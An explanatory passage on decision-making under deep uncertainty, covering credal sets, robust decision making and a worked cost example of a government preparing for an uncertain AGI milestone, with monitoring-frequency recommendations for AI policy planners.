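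DiGiovanni denies that credal sets force anyone into such losses. A person can avoid this loss by planning for both bets at the start, since accepting both has a higher expected value than refusing both under every probability function in the set. But the person then can't apply the unanimity rule to each decision separately. Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities in a doctoral thesis and applies them to climate policy, concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

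### Robust decision making

When the range doesn't settle a choice, the options themselves may be the problem. Robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed for problems such as climate policy, looks for a plan that does acceptably well across the whole range:

1. List several plans, and decide what counts as acceptable.
2. Calculate how each plan does under many combinations of the uncertain inputs, without first deciding how likely each combination is.
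3. Find the conditions under which each plan fails.
4. Change the plans to deal with those conditions, and test them again.

Suppose the government has a third option. It spends $3 billion now on monitoring and preparation, and another $9 billion on the full precaution if it sees a warning that the milestone is near. If the milestone is coming, there is a 90% chance of a warning in time, and there are no false alarms. The expected cost in billions of dollars is

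3 + *p* × (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 40) = 3 + 12.1*p*

| Plan | Cost at *p* = 5% | Cost at *p* = 25% | Cost at *p* = 60% | Most it can exceed the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $2 billion | $10 billion | $24 billion | $14 billion |
| Buy the precaution now | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Prepare and wait for a warning | $3.6 billion | $6 billion | $10.3 billion | $1.6 billion |

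If a plan is acceptable when it costs at most $3 billion more than the cheapest plan at each probability from 5% to 60%, only the third plan qualifies. The government can choose it without deciding where in the range the true probability lies. But the plan no longer qualifies if the chance of a timely warning falls below about 75%. The choice then depends mainly on whether a warning would come in time, which may be easier to investigate than the date of the milestone.

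Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that AI policy planners treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. Some investments, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others make sense only for particular dates, so governments should decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Their examples of such evidence include AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

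They also weigh the harm of acting too late against the harm of acting too soon. If AGI arrives early and governments aren't ready, the harm will be obvious. The harm from acting too soon is easier to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that a badly designed rule prevented. This is a good reason to prefer plans that begin with cheap preparation, provided the warning comes early enough.

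That condition may not hold. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow and governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude led rose so fast in 2026 that a government checking once a year could easily miss such a figure passing 50%. More frequent monitoring would cost more but could still be worthwhile. In the example, if annual checks gave only a 50% chance of a timely warning, waiting could cost up to $7.7 billion more than the cheapest plan. Spending an extra $1 billion on monthly checks that restored the chance to 90% would reduce that maximum to $2.6 billion, which is acceptable again.
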